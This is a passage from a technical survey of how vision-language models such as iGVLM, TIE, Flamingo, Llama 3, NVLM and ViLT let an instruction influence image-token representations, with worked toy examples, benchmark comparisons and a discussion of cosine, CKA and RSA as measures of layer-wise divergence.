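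Suppose the first entry measures how animal-like a patch is and the second how screen-like. A cat patch is (3, 0) and a television patch is (0, 3). A question about the cat might produce the scale (2, 0.5) and no shift, which strengthens the cat patch to (6, 0) and weakens the television patch to (0, 1.5). Only the lengths change, so the cosine similarity between old and new is 1 for both patches, and a researcher who relied on cosine alone would miss the effect. A shift adds the same vector to every patch, whatever the image contains, so it can directly add information about the instruction even to a blank image.

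Language-conditioned normalisation applies the same scale and shift just after a layer has normalised its features. *iGVLM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a current form of it in a CLIP vision encoder. CLIP's text encoder reduces the instruction, cut to 77 tokens if necessary, to a single vector. Each block of the vision encoder uses this vector to calculate its own scales and shifts for its attention and feed-forward steps, so the instruction can change the patch features from the first block onward.

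iGVLM runs this conditioned encoder beside an unmodified one and adds their outputs:

$$y = \mathcal{Z}(\mathrm{Norm}(y_q)) + y_0$$

$y_q$ comes from the conditioned branch and $y_0$ from the ordinary one, whose output is the same for every instruction. The projection $\mathcal{Z}$ starts at zero, so the instruction has no effect on the encoder's output at the start of training, unlike in QA-ViT. Removing the ordinary branch lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's VQAv2 score from 80.2 to 60.2.

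On MMStar, iGVLM raised LLaVA-1.5's average from 30.3 to 34.7 in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 32.8 to 36.4 in the larger one. But much of this gain may have little to do with the instruction. When Liu, Li and colleagues removed the conditioned normalisation from the larger model, it still scored 35.1, keeping almost two thirds of the gain. The rest of the second branch, with its added weights, apparently accounts for that part. On VizWiz, removing the normalisation eliminated the entire gain. A version with a 3-billion-parameter language model rose from 16.8 to 21.3 on MMStar, but guessing would score about 25, so this rise is not good evidence of better vision.

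The study includes a more direct test, a benchmark called MM4 with four questions about each of 180 images. If a model adapts its image features to the question, it should do better at answering several questions about the same image. Liu, Li and colleagues count the images on which a model answers at least one, two, three or all four questions correctly. iGVLM answered all four correctly on more images than LLaVA-1.5 with three of the four language models they tried (17 to 13, 23 to 18 and 29 to 27), but on fewer with the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters (16 to 19). They also give the other counts for the three larger models, and with each of these, iGVLM answered at least three questions correctly on fewer images than LLaVA-1.5.

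Adding up the four counts gives the total number of correct answers, since an image with three correct answers appears in three of the counts. Out of 720 questions, the totals for the three larger models are:

| Language model | LLaVA-1.5 | iGVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 404 | 395 |
| Vicuna-7B | 344 | 345 |
| Vicuna-13B | 369 | 372 |

Conditioning the encoder on the instruction made almost no difference to overall accuracy, even on the benchmark designed to favor instruction-dependent features. At most, it changed how the correct answers were distributed across the images.

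### Text in every encoder layer

Thirukovalluru and colleagues return to attention but give the encoder access to the text in every layer. Their encoder, TIE, processes the image patches together with question vectors from a frozen T5 text encoder. Patches can attend to the question vectors, but not vice versa. Unlike the instruction tokens in a Q-Former, the question vectors therefore never contain visual information and can't carry it from one patch to another.

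Thirukovalluru and colleagues started from PerceptionLM, an open model from Meta, and trained one version with TIE and one with the ordinary encoder. They used identical batches and the same number of steps for both, and kept the language model frozen. TIE raised the average on eight benchmarks from 60.5 to 62.0 with a 1-billion-parameter language model and from 64.3 to 65.5 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

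The gain was largest where one small view of the image loses detail. On DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, the smaller model improved from 68.6 to 73.9 with one tile of 448 by 448 pixels. The original PerceptionLM scores 90.7 with up to 36 tiles, so giving the encoder the instruction recovered only part of the benefit of higher resolution. TIE performed about as well as the ordinary encoder on captioning and on benchmarks where the text matters more than the picture.

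Thirukovalluru and colleagues also report that TIE remains strong when it receives a generic query instead of the real question, and conclude that training with text made the encoder better in general. That improvement would come from the weights, as in the training methods discussed earlier, and not from the instruction given at inference. Both effects can contribute to the same score, so the 1.5-point gain does not measure how much it helps to make the patch features depend on the question.

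*Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) uses a frozen text-to-image generator as the vision encoder and gives it the question in place of the usual image description. The generator was trained to make images match their descriptions, so it would not be surprising if its features carried traces of the question.

### What the causal decoder can add

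All of these designs send image tokens to a decoder, and in an image-first prompt with a causal mask the earlier proof still applies from that point on. If $z_1(q), z_2(q), \dots$ are the connector's outputs under question $q$, the hidden state at image position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_i^{\ell} = f_i^{\ell}\big(z_1(q), \dots, z_i(q)\big)$$

The question appears only in the connector's outputs. The decoder can transform the difference between two questions, but it can't give the image positions any more information about either one.

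A transformed difference can still grow and spread. In the toy decoder, each layer adds to each value the mean of the values it can see. Suppose the connector produces 1 and 3 for one question, and 2 and 3 for the other:

| Stage | Image tokens, question about sport | Image tokens, question about the cat | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector output | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
| After decoder layer 1 | 2 and 5 | 4 and 5.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
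| After decoder layer 2 | 4 and 8.5 | 8 and 10.25 | 4 and 1.75 |

The second image token is identical when it enters the decoder but differs after one layer because it attends to the first image token. The differences grow in both layers, although neither image token can attend to the question. A real decoder can also shrink these differences.

It still matters whether the prompt comes before or after the image tokens. *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (Choraria, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes the decoder-only version of InstructBLIP with the prompt before the Q-Former's output, whereas BLIP-2 puts the image vectors first. With the prompt first, the image tokens could receive the instruction in the Q-Former and again in the decoder, starting at layer 1, and the formula above would no longer hold.

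The design also determines how much work a model can reuse when a user asks a new question about the same picture:

| Design | Where two instructions can first produce a difference | What a new instruction leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 without question fine-tuning, causal decoder | Nowhere at image positions | Everything up to the last image token |
| InstructBLIP | The queries, after the Q-Former's first self-attention step | The encoder's output |
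| Q-Adapt | The queries, then the patch features after the encoder | The encoder's output |
| QA-ViT | First fused encoder layer | The encoder layers below it |
| iGVLM | First block of the conditioned branch | The ordinary branch |
| TIE | First encoder layer | The patch vectors that enter it |

For each new question, InstructBLIP reruns the Q-Former and passes its few image tokens through the decoder, which takes little compute. TIE has to rerun nearly the whole encoder on every tile before running the decoder.

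## Cross-attention designs and the direction in which information flows

Some models keep image tokens out of the decoder's sequence, and text positions attend to the image features through cross-attention. Whether the instruction can change the image features then depends on whether any layer also works in the opposite direction. The term "cross-attention" covers both directions, since it means that vectors in one set, $A$, attend to vectors in another, $B$. The result, written $\mathrm{CrossAttn}(A,B)$, has one row for each vector in $A$, and the model usually adds it to $A$, leaving $B$ unchanged. The text therefore changes if $A$ is the text and $B$ is the image, and the image changes if the roles are swapped. *Prompt-Aware Adapter* (2024) places Flamingo, an early and influential model, among the designs that update the text, because text supplies its queries. The paper's own adapter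 does the opposite and produces image tokens that depend on the prompt.

Descriptions of these models often obscure which way information flows. In *ViCA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the connection through which text tokens attend to image tokens "text-to-vision" attention. *Just MLPs* calls the same connection "visual-to-text" attention, because information flows from the image to the text. *From Pixels to Prompts* presents ViLBERT, LXMERT and Flamingo as examples of one pattern, although a question can change the image vectors only in the first two. It is safer to check which side the layer updates than to rely on the name.

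### Flamingo

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) connects a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model through two newly trained components.

The first is a resampler. It has 64 learned vectors, which pass through six layers and gather information from the encoder's features, much as the queries in a Q-Former do. It always produces 64 image vectors, whatever the size of the picture. No text enters it, so for an image $x$ and encoder $E$ its output is the same under every instruction:

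$$R = \mathrm{Resampler}(E(x))$$

The second component is a gated cross-attention layer, placed in front of some of the language model's own layers. If $y$ is the matrix of text hidden states, it computes

$$\hat{y} = y + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(y,R), \qquad y' = \hat{y} + \tanh(\beta)\,\mathrm{FFN}(\hat{y})$$

and passes $y'$ to the frozen layer that follows. The gates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers that start at 0. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the model's output at the start of training is exactly that of the original language model, and the picture gains influence gradually. Both equations update $y$, and neither updates $R$.

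Suppose the prompt is the living-room photo followed by "Question: What is the cat doing? Answer:". The resampler turns the photo into 64 vectors. In the first gated layer, each text position after the photo compares its query with the 64 keys and adds a gated average of the values to its hidden state. The frozen layer then passes this image information between text positions. The largest version repeats this process at 12 points among its 80 language-model layers. Each gated layer computes its own keys and values, but from the same 64 vectors. At the last position, the model predicts a word such as "sleeping".

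With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gate is about 0.46, so the 7.6 and −7.6 that a text position received from the image in the earlier example would shrink to about 3.5 and −3.5.

A mask lets each text position attend only to the last image before it, and text before the first image attends to no image. Information from earlier images can still reach later text positions through the text positions that attended to those images. Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo on sequences with at most five images, but it could use 32 example images in a prompt.

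### Llama 3 and a more recent model

Meta used the same one-way arrangement for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a cross-attention layer follows every fourth self-attention layer of the language model. In the 405-billion-parameter version, the cross-attention layers have about 100 billion parameters. Meta kept the language model frozen while training the vision components.

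Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *NVLM* that Llama 3 has gated cross-attention but no resampler, so its text tokens attend to many more image vectors than Flamingo's do. In Llama 3's training data, images averaged 2,308 tokens and their accompanying text averaged 192. Each image vector combines the vision encoder's final output with features from five of its earlier layers. The image tokens pass only through the encoder and the cross-attention layers, so the text never updates them.

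Llama 3's experimental speech module instead puts speech vectors directly into the language model's sequence, after a system prompt that asks for a transcription or a translation. The hidden states at speech positions can therefore depend on the instruction, whereas Llama 3's image representations cannot.

The released Llama 3.2 11B also uses image features as keys and values, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) confirms. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 instead take image features as tokens in the prompt.

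Most recent models have followed the second approach. To find out how much accuracy the choice costs, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, added vision to the text-only model Helium1-2B in both ways, with the same training data. Their cross-attention runs alongside the language model's self-attention, and the layer adds both results to the text. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | Image tokens in the sequence | One-way cross-attention |
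|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, questions about charts | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| InfoVQA, questions about infographics | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| DocVQA, questions about documents | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| TextVQA, text in photos | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| GQA, general questions about photos | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| AI2D, questions about diagrams | 64.6 | 66.2 |

The average loss was 1.5%. When Böhle and colleagues instead converted an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average loss was 6.8%, and the infographics score fell from 75.1 to 57.4. They trained only the new layers and the end of the vision encoder, so the rest of the model could not adapt.

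The gap doesn't isolate the value of making image tokens depend on the instruction, because the two designs also differ in whether they update image tokens at all, how many parameters they have, and how text tokens divide their attention between the text and the image.

### Why the order of the prompt cannot help the image

In a one-way design, the image vectors are computed without the instruction, and no later step changes them. They are therefore the same for every instruction, wherever it appears in the prompt. Even a system prompt, which can change the image tokens in an ordinary causal decoder, has no effect on them.

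In a cross-attention version of the toy model, the image vectors are 1 and 3, the text token is 5 or −1, and a layer adds the mean of the image values to the text token. With the image first, the text token becomes 7 or 1. With the text first, Flamingo's mask prevents the text token from attending to the image, so it stays at 5 or −1. The image vectors stay at 1 and 3 in all four cases, whereas in the toy decoder with the text first, they became 4 and 6 under one question and 1 and 4 under the other.

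Putting the question before the image in Flamingo therefore only restricts which tokens can use the image. The question's tokens lose access to it, and only the tokens after the image, such as "Answer:", can combine the two. A causal decoder has the same restriction, but its image tokens at least depend on the question, which Flamingo's do not. The single-image models from Böhle and colleagues have the same limitation as Flamingo, since they also let only the text after an image attend to it.

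The image's cached keys and values can therefore be reused with any prompt, even if the question comes before the image or the system prompt changes.

The video models from Böhle and colleagues are a partial exception. To save memory, each text token in these models attends only to the latest frame. The chat template already places a marker token after every frame, and these markers serve as compressed records of earlier frames. A marker attends to its frame in the cross-attention layers and can attend to earlier text in the self-attention layers. If a user asks "Does the cat leave the room?" before the video starts, the markers can depend on that question, and so can what the model retains of each frame, but the frame's image vectors stay the same. An early instruction could therefore help a one-way model with video, although the study didn't compare prompt orders.

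### When the text selects image features

*Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the prompt to select which image features Llama 3.2 keeps. For each attention head in the first cross-attention layer, the method adds up the attention that each image feature receives from all the text tokens, then selects the features with the highest totals. Later layers receive only the features selected for at least one head.

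In an ordinary decoder, dropping some image tokens changes the representations of those that remain. In Llama 3.2, image features do not attend to one another after they leave the vision encoder, so dropping some leaves the vectors of the rest unchanged. The instruction can therefore affect which features are kept, but it cannot change their vectors.

Even that selection may depend little on the instruction. In an example with one image, Lee and colleagues found that most of the text tokens attended to the same features, and that the pattern barely changed between layers. Using the text to select about 41% of the features lowered the 11-billion-parameter model's score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, from 72.6 to 71.4, while keeping every second feature lowered it to 71.8. The text-based selection did better on open-ended questions, scoring 88.3 compared with 85.9. These scores don't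 show whether a different question about the same picture would change the selection.

### Differences at the text positions

Since the image vectors are the same under both instructions, an experimenter who runs a one-way model with two questions can find differences only at text positions. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the hidden states at one position under the two questions. After the gated cross-attention step, they differ by

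$$\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2 = (y_1 - y_2) + \tanh(\alpha)\big[\mathrm{CrossAttn}(y_1,R) - \mathrm{CrossAttn}(y_2,R)\big]$$

The first term is present before the layer attends to the image, and in the first gated layer it comes only from the words of the questions. The second term comes from attending to the image differently. After the first gated layer, the two mix because the next layer receives their sum as input.

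In the toy example, the text tokens 5 and −1 became 7 and 1. They differ by 6 before and after cross-attention adds image information, so the whole difference comes from the words. A large difference at the text positions is therefore not evidence that the model took different information from the image for the two questions.

Dai, Lee and colleagues explain that Flamingo's gates can be switched off for text-only tasks, so the gates offer a rough control. Running both questions with the gates closed shows how far the text states diverge without any picture. Subtracting that divergence from the difference with the gates open only approximates the effect of reading the image, because later layers don't treat the two parts separately.

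Liu, Wu and colleagues measure where the image changes the text states in a single run with one instruction. They compute the cosine similarity between text states just before and just after those states attend to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a decoder that holds image tokens in its sequence, the image's effect was concentrated in a few early and middle layers and peaked around layer 10.

### Image vectors that change with depth but not with the instruction

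As DeepStack showed, an image vector can change from layer to layer without any influence from the text. Böhle and colleagues tested a version of their model in which image vectors pass through the language model's feed-forward networks. These networks process each vector separately, so the question still cannot affect the image vectors. In a small-scale comparison, the updates raised the average score from 54.7 to 56.0, with the largest gains in reading documents and text in photos, but they increased training memory use by about three quarters.

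*Just MLPs* introduces δ-Vision, which replaces the decoder's updates to image tokens with small adapters. If $Z$ is the connector's output, the image vectors available to the text at layer $\ell$ are

$$M_\ell = Z + \phi(ZD_\ell)\,U_\ell$$

where $D_\ell$ and $U_\ell$ are narrow learned matrices and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Text positions read $M_\ell$ and never write to it. Every layer gets a different version of the image, and all the versions are the same for every question. On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 80.1 in its original form and 74.4 with these adapters. A variant that builds each layer's version from the previous one scored 75.4.

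Liu, Wu and colleagues went further and kept the connector's output unchanged throughout the decoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the attention updates to image tokens left 91.7% of the original performance, and removing the feed-forward updates left 71.2%. After training with the updates removed, the figures rose to 100.2% and 99.2%. Their final design, ViCA, removes both kinds of update and lets text tokens attend to image tokens in only a few layers. It kept 98% of the original performance across three LLaVA-1.5 models.

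These results suggest that a decoder can do without most of its own processing of image tokens. But in the image-first prompts that Liu, Wu and colleagues describe, the question couldn't affect that processing, so the experiments can't show whether updates that depend on the question would be equally dispensable.

### ViLBERT, LXMERT and ViLT

Before Flamingo, many vision-language models let image and text update each other. ViLBERT and LXMERT, both from 2019, represent a picture by the features of regions that an object detector has found. The regions and the words first pass through separate stacks of layers. In the cross-modal layers, each side then reads the other. Leaving out the self-attention and feed-forward steps, for image vectors $V$ and text vectors $T$:

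$$V' = V + \mathrm{CrossAttn}(V,T), \qquad T' = T + \mathrm{CrossAttn}(T,V)$$

The second equation is Flamingo's without the gate. Flamingo has no counterpart to the first equation, which lets the question change the image vectors from the first cross-modal layer onward. In the toy model, image vectors of 1 and 3 become 6 and 8 when the text token is 5, and 0 and 2 when it is −1.

ViLT, from 2021, dropped the object detector and the separate stacks. It feeds projected image patches and word vectors into a single transformer where every position can attend to every other, so the question can change the image tokens from layer 1, as under a prefix mask. Its image tokens depend on the question earlier than ViLBERT's do, even though ViLBERT has cross-attention layers and ViLT has none.

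These models were encoders that didn't write free text. For question answering, they were typically fine-tuned to choose from a fixed list of answers. Flamingo could write its answers and learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. With 32 examples, it beat the best fine-tuned models on six of 16 benchmarks. Decoders that take image tokens directly into their sequence then largely replaced Flamingo's design too. Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the decoders' simpler architecture and closer integration of image and text. *Nemotron-H* (2025) gives similar reasons for choosing a decoder-only design over cross-attention, including simplicity and fewer added parameters.

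### Hybrids

Dai, Lee and colleagues used the same data to build three versions of NVLM: one with image tokens in the decoder's sequence, one with gated cross-attention, and a hybrid called NVLM-H. The sequence version read text in images more accurately, while the cross-attention version handled large images more efficiently.

NVLM-H feeds a thumbnail of the whole image into the decoder as ordinary image tokens. The high-resolution tiles stay outside the sequence, and the decoder accesses them through gated cross-attention.

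The same photo therefore has two representations, and the question can affect only one of them. If the question comes before the thumbnail, the thumbnail's hidden states can depend on it from the first decoder layer, but the tile features can't, whatever the order. Suppose the question is "What does the small print say?" and only the tiles are sharp enough to show the print. Putting the question first could change how the decoder represents the general scene, but not the vectors that contain the print. An experimenter who recorded only one of the two representations could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether the instruction changes the other.

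### A test for an unfamiliar model

We can find out whether an instruction can change an image vector by checking whether any operation that updates the vector has an input that depends on the text. Attention updates the vectors that supply the queries. Feed-forward networks, adapters and the addition of encoder features also update vectors. The inputs to check include anything that sets an attention weight, a scale or a gate, since text can act through these without adding any values of its own.

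By the path rule, the instruction can also reach image tokens through intermediate vectors. We can find these indirect paths by marking the instruction tokens, then going layer by layer and marking every vector that depends on a marked one. The layer where an image vector is first marked is the earliest at which the instruction can change an image-token representation.

| Image vectors | What writes to them after the vision encoder | Earliest layer at which an instruction can change them |
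|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Resampler, without text | None |
| Cross-attention with feed-forward updates, Böhle and colleagues | Feed-forward networks | None |
| δ-Vision | One adapter per layer | None |
| ViLBERT and LXMERT | Cross-attention to text, among others | First cross-modal layer |
| ViLT | Self-attention over image and text | Layer 1 |
| NVLM-H, thumbnail | The decoder's own layers | Decoder layer 1, if the instruction comes first |
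| NVLM-H, tiles | Nothing that receives text | None |

Whether text selects which image vectors are kept needs to be checked separately from whether it changes them. In the trimmed Llama 3.2, no operation that writes to an image vector receives text, but the text still determines which image vectors are available to later layers.

If the weights are available, software can help with the search by calculating the derivative of each image vector with respect to the instruction's word vectors. A clearly nonzero derivative proves that a path exists. A zero derivative is weaker evidence that no path exists, because a gate may happen to be closed, and a step that keeps the highest-scoring tokens can respond to the instruction without producing a derivative.

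## What layer-wise divergence can mean in each design

Layer-wise divergence is how much an image's token representations differ at each layer under two different instructions. Its meaning depends on the model's design. A cosine similarity of 0.98 after the first decoder layer is unremarkable if the instruction came before the image. If the image came first in a causal decoder, the same value points to a mistake in the set-up. If the model has a Q-Former that receives the instruction, the difference may have arisen before the decoder.

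### What the design determines in advance

The table assumes that both runs use the same weights and pixels. "Zero" means zero apart from rounding error. The rows for token selection, query transformers and conditioned encoders assume a causal decoder that receives the image first.

| Design | Earliest possible layer | Divergence at the decoder's input | Behaviour over depth | What a non-zero value can show |
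|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, image first | None | Zero | Zero in every layer | Rounding, or a set-up that breaks an assumption of the proof |
| Causal decoder, instruction first | Decoder layer 1 | Zero | Can grow or shrink from layer 1 | An effect of the instruction: copied text, a general shift or changed visual content |
| Instruction selects image tokens partway | First layer after the selection | Zero | Zero up to the selection, then possible in the surviving tokens | Surviving tokens that attended to different neighbours |
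| Prefix mask or modality-mutual attention | Decoder layer 1 | Zero | Can grow or shrink from layer 1 | As for instruction first, or visual information passed between patches by the instruction tokens |
| Encoder-decoder language model | Language-encoder layer 1 | Usually non-zero | Fixed once the language encoder finishes | As for a prefix mask |
| Diffusion model with full attention | Layer 1 of the first step | Zero | Can change with every layer and every step | The instruction's effect at the first step, and later also that of the partly written answer |
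| Query transformer that receives the instruction | Its first self-attention step | Usually non-zero | The decoder transforms the difference but adds nothing about the instruction | Different visual information, or text that the queries carry |
| Conditioned vision encoder | First conditioned encoder layer | Usually non-zero | As for the query transformer | As for the query transformer |
| One-way cross-attention | None | Zero | Zero, even if the image vectors change with depth | A mistake, or a recording from text positions |
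| Two-way cross-attention | First cross-modal layer | Zero before that layer | Can grow or shrink from there | As for a prefix mask |

With ordinary trained weights, changing the instruction will almost always change image-token representations at least slightly at the earliest layer where the design allows it. A report that "the instruction influences the image from layer 1" may therefore reflect only the attention mask. The more informative results are the size of the difference at each layer, what information it carries, and whether the answer depends on it. A claim that "the effect begins at layer 12" is also about size, because the starting layer depends on the similarity cut-off. Cosine similarity will usually fall to 0.95 at a later layer than it falls to 0.99.

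Nothing uses the hidden states that the last layer produces for image tokens, because the model predicts the next word from the final position alone and the last layer's attention uses keys and values computed from the previous layer's output. The cosine of 0.825 in the living-room experiment compares these final states, so that difference can't have affected an answer, although the smaller differences in earlier layers could have.

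The layers with the largest divergence may also not matter most for vision. When Liu and colleagues tested the image values in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, performance at segmenting images peaked at layers 14–15 and then dropped steeply, while performance at matching points between images improved in layers 7–10 and then declined steadily. If divergence keeps growing after layer 15, it does so while the tokens become less useful for both tasks.

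As DeepStack showed, image vectors can change across layers without any influence from the instruction. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares a design that puts image tokens in the decoder's sequence with two that inject image features layer by layer. The image tokens in the sequence moved steadily closer to the text tokens' representations, while the injected features stayed apart from them at every depth. Image tokens that come to resemble text may therefore seem to have taken in information from the instruction when they haven't.

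### Why layer 1 receives words and not questions

In an instruction-first prompt, the image tokens in decoder layer 1 attend to words that no layer has yet combined into a question. The value at instruction position $j$ is

$$v_j^{1} = W_V\,\mathrm{norm}(e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the word's vector from the lookup table and $W_V$ is the layer's value matrix. "Is the cat on the sofa?" and "Is the sofa on the cat?" use the same words, so apart from small differences such as capital letters, they supply the same set of values. Rotary position encoding can change how much attention each word receives, but none of these values represents which of the two is on top.

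Image tokens can start to receive information about combinations of words only at layer 2, once the later words of the question have attended to the earlier ones. A difference after layer 1 therefore mostly reflects which words the question contains. Changing "cat" to "television" may produce a larger difference than reversing the meaning of the sentence.

Designs differ in where they combine the question's words. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also starts from separate word vectors. TIE instead runs the question through a complete text encoder first, so even its first vision-encoder layer can respond to the question as a whole.

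### Cosine, CKA and representational similarity analysis

Cosine similarity compares each image token with its counterpart in the other run. Two other common measures compare the relations among the tokens instead.

The first is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each image token under the first instruction and one column for each entry of the hidden state. Let $Y$ be the same for the second instruction. After subtracting each column's mean,

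$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This amounts to listing the dot products between all pairs of tokens in each run and comparing the two lists. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It calculates the distance between every pair of tokens in each run, then correlates the two sets of distances:

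$$D^{X}_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\big(D^{X}_{ij},\, D^{Y}_{ij}\big)$$

This version uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Others use one minus the cosine or one minus the correlation, so a paper that reports RSA needs to specify the distance. The choice affects which changes the measure ignores:

| Change to all tokens in one run | Cosine of each token with its counterpart | Linear CKA | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, cosine distance |
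|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to every token | Detects | Ignores | Ignores | Detects |
| Multiply every token by the same positive number | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiply each token by its own positive number | Ignores | Detects | Detects | Ignores |
| Rotate every token in the same way | Detects | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

*System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under certain conditions, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains why the two scores usually move together and how the choice of samples can make them diverge. It also warns that a CKA score applies only to the representations used to compute it. A score from one photo therefore describes only that photo's tokens.

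Cosine similarity can fall below 1 while CKA stays at 1. Suppose an image has two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1) under one instruction and (2, 1) and (1, 2) under another. Each token has a cosine similarity of 0.894 with its counterpart. But the second instruction has only added (1, 1) to both tokens, and CKA centres the tokens by subtracting their mean before comparing them. The mean is (0.5, 0.5) in the first run and (1.5, 1.5) in the second, so centring leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) in both, and CKA is 1.

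With two tokens, however, CKA is 1 for almost any change, because two centred points always lie opposite each other. A third token, (1, 1), makes the test meaningful:

| Change | Cosines of the three tokens | Mean cosine | CKA | RSA, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (1, 1) to every token | 0.894, 0.894, 1 | 0.930 | 1 | 1 |
| Change only the third token, to (3, 1) | 1, 1, 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.49 | −0.88 |

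A shift that all the image tokens share can alter mean cosine more than a change in how the tokens relate to one another. CKA and RSA show no difference for the shared shift but can show a large one when the relations change. Reporting mean cosine alongside CKA or RSA helps to distinguish the two.

A CKA of 1 doesn't show that the instruction had no effect. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores rotations, because two separately trained networks can hold the same information along different axes. But two runs of one model use the same weights, so their later layers respond to the same particular directions. Applying the same 90-degree rotation to every token's representation in one run would leave CKA at 1, yet it might completely change the next layer's output.

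The same caution applies to the Gemma-4 12B experiment by Harwath, Raj and colleagues, in which CKA stayed close to 1.0 until layer 12. If they calculated CKA within each photo, the caption could have added the same vector to every image token in the earlier layers without lowering the score.

CKA also tends to be too high when there are few tokens and many dimensions. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors with $p$ independent entries each, it is roughly $p/(p+n)$, or 0.91 for 256 tokens with 2,560 entries each. Real hidden states vary along far fewer independent directions, so the bias should be smaller. A researcher can use a corrected formula, as discussed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), or shuffle the token order in one run to measure the score for unrelated pairings.

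A few huge entries can mask real differences in cosine similarity, as described earlier, but they can also exaggerate a change. Suppose a token has one entry of 60 and 3,600 entries of 1. If an instruction halved the large entry and left the rest unchanged, the cosine similarity would fall to 0.95.

In the living-room experiment, Abhinandan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the size of the change across patches was 6.8 times its mean. After they put every dimension on the same scale, the ratio fell to 0.69, so most of the apparent hot spots came from outlier dimensions. CKA doesn't fully avoid this problem. Its centring removes a large entry that is the same in every token, but an entry that varies strongly between tokens still dominates the dot products. The scaling factors should be computed from a separate set of images and be the same for both runs.

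An average over all image tokens can also make a change look smaller than it is. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), about 40% of image tokens at the decoder's input are either "sink" tokens, which are nearly the same for every picture, or "dead" tokens. If an instruction left these tokens unchanged and lowered the cosine of the other 60% to 0.80, the average would be 0.88. A plot of the individual cosines would show whether instructions do leave these tokens unchanged.

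### Controls for a single image

The first comparison is between identical runs, with the changes in batch size described earlier, to measure how much difference rounding can produce. The difference found in any other comparison has to be larger than that to count as more than rounding.

The next comparison is between paraphrases, such as "What is the cat doing?" and "What is the cat up to?" If they separate the image tokens as much as a question about the cat and one about the television do, the difference is a response to wording. Salazar and colleagues found that paraphrasing didn't change the route visual information took to the answer, but it may still change the hidden states.

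Replacing the question with irrelevant text tests whether any text would change the image tokens as much. The two texts need the same number of tokens, since a longer one can take more of each image token's attention. Abhinandan and colleagues tried a related control for accuracy. Adding 5, 40 or 120 filler tokens after the question left Qwen3-VL-8B's question-first score at about 0.266, compared with 0.270 without them. Their measurements of the image tokens had no such control, because they used the image alone as the baseline. The 92–96% of the effect that the two questions shared could therefore be a response to being given a question or to being given any text.

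A blank image removes the picture's content. If the tokens of a plain grey square still differ between the question about the cat and the question about the television, the difference can't be information about a cat or a television in the picture. However, blank images are unusual inputs, and a model may process them differently from ordinary pictures. Salazar and colleagues tried noise, all-black and all-white images, and a similar variety would be sensible here. CKA is a poor measure for this control, since the tokens of a blank image may be so alike that centring leaves little except noise.

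Subtracting the blank-image difference from the difference on a real photo isolates the visual part only if the model adds the effects of text and image together. Testing whether it does requires a second picture.

### Two images and two instructions

The experiment has four runs, which combine images $A$ and $B$ with instructions $q_1$ and $q_2$. The interaction term is the difference between two differences:

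$$\Delta_i^{\ell} = \big[h_i^{\ell}(A,q_1) - h_i^{\ell}(A,q_2)\big] - \big[h_i^{\ell}(B,q_1) - h_i^{\ell}(B,q_2)\big]$$

If changing the instruction has the same effect on both photos, $\Delta$ is zero. Suppose photo $A$ shows a cat on a sofa and photo $B$ shows the same sofa without the cat. If an instruction about the cat adds the same "cat question" signal to every image token in both photos, the signal cancels. If the instruction instead strengthens the cat's features, the effect should appear mainly in photo $A$, at the positions that cover the cat.

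The two pictures need the same number of image tokens, and it helps if they differ only in the object of interest. Otherwise, position $i$ may cover a paw in one picture and a curtain in the other.

A non-zero interaction isn't proof of changed visual content, because nonlinear steps can create one by themselves. Suppose a token is (3, 0) in photo $A$ and (0, 3) in photo $B$. Instruction $q_1$ adds (0, 4) to both, and $q_2$ adds nothing. So far, the interaction is zero. Now scale every vector to length 1, as a simple form of normalisation:

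| Photo | Token under $q_1$ | Token under $q_2$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| $B$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

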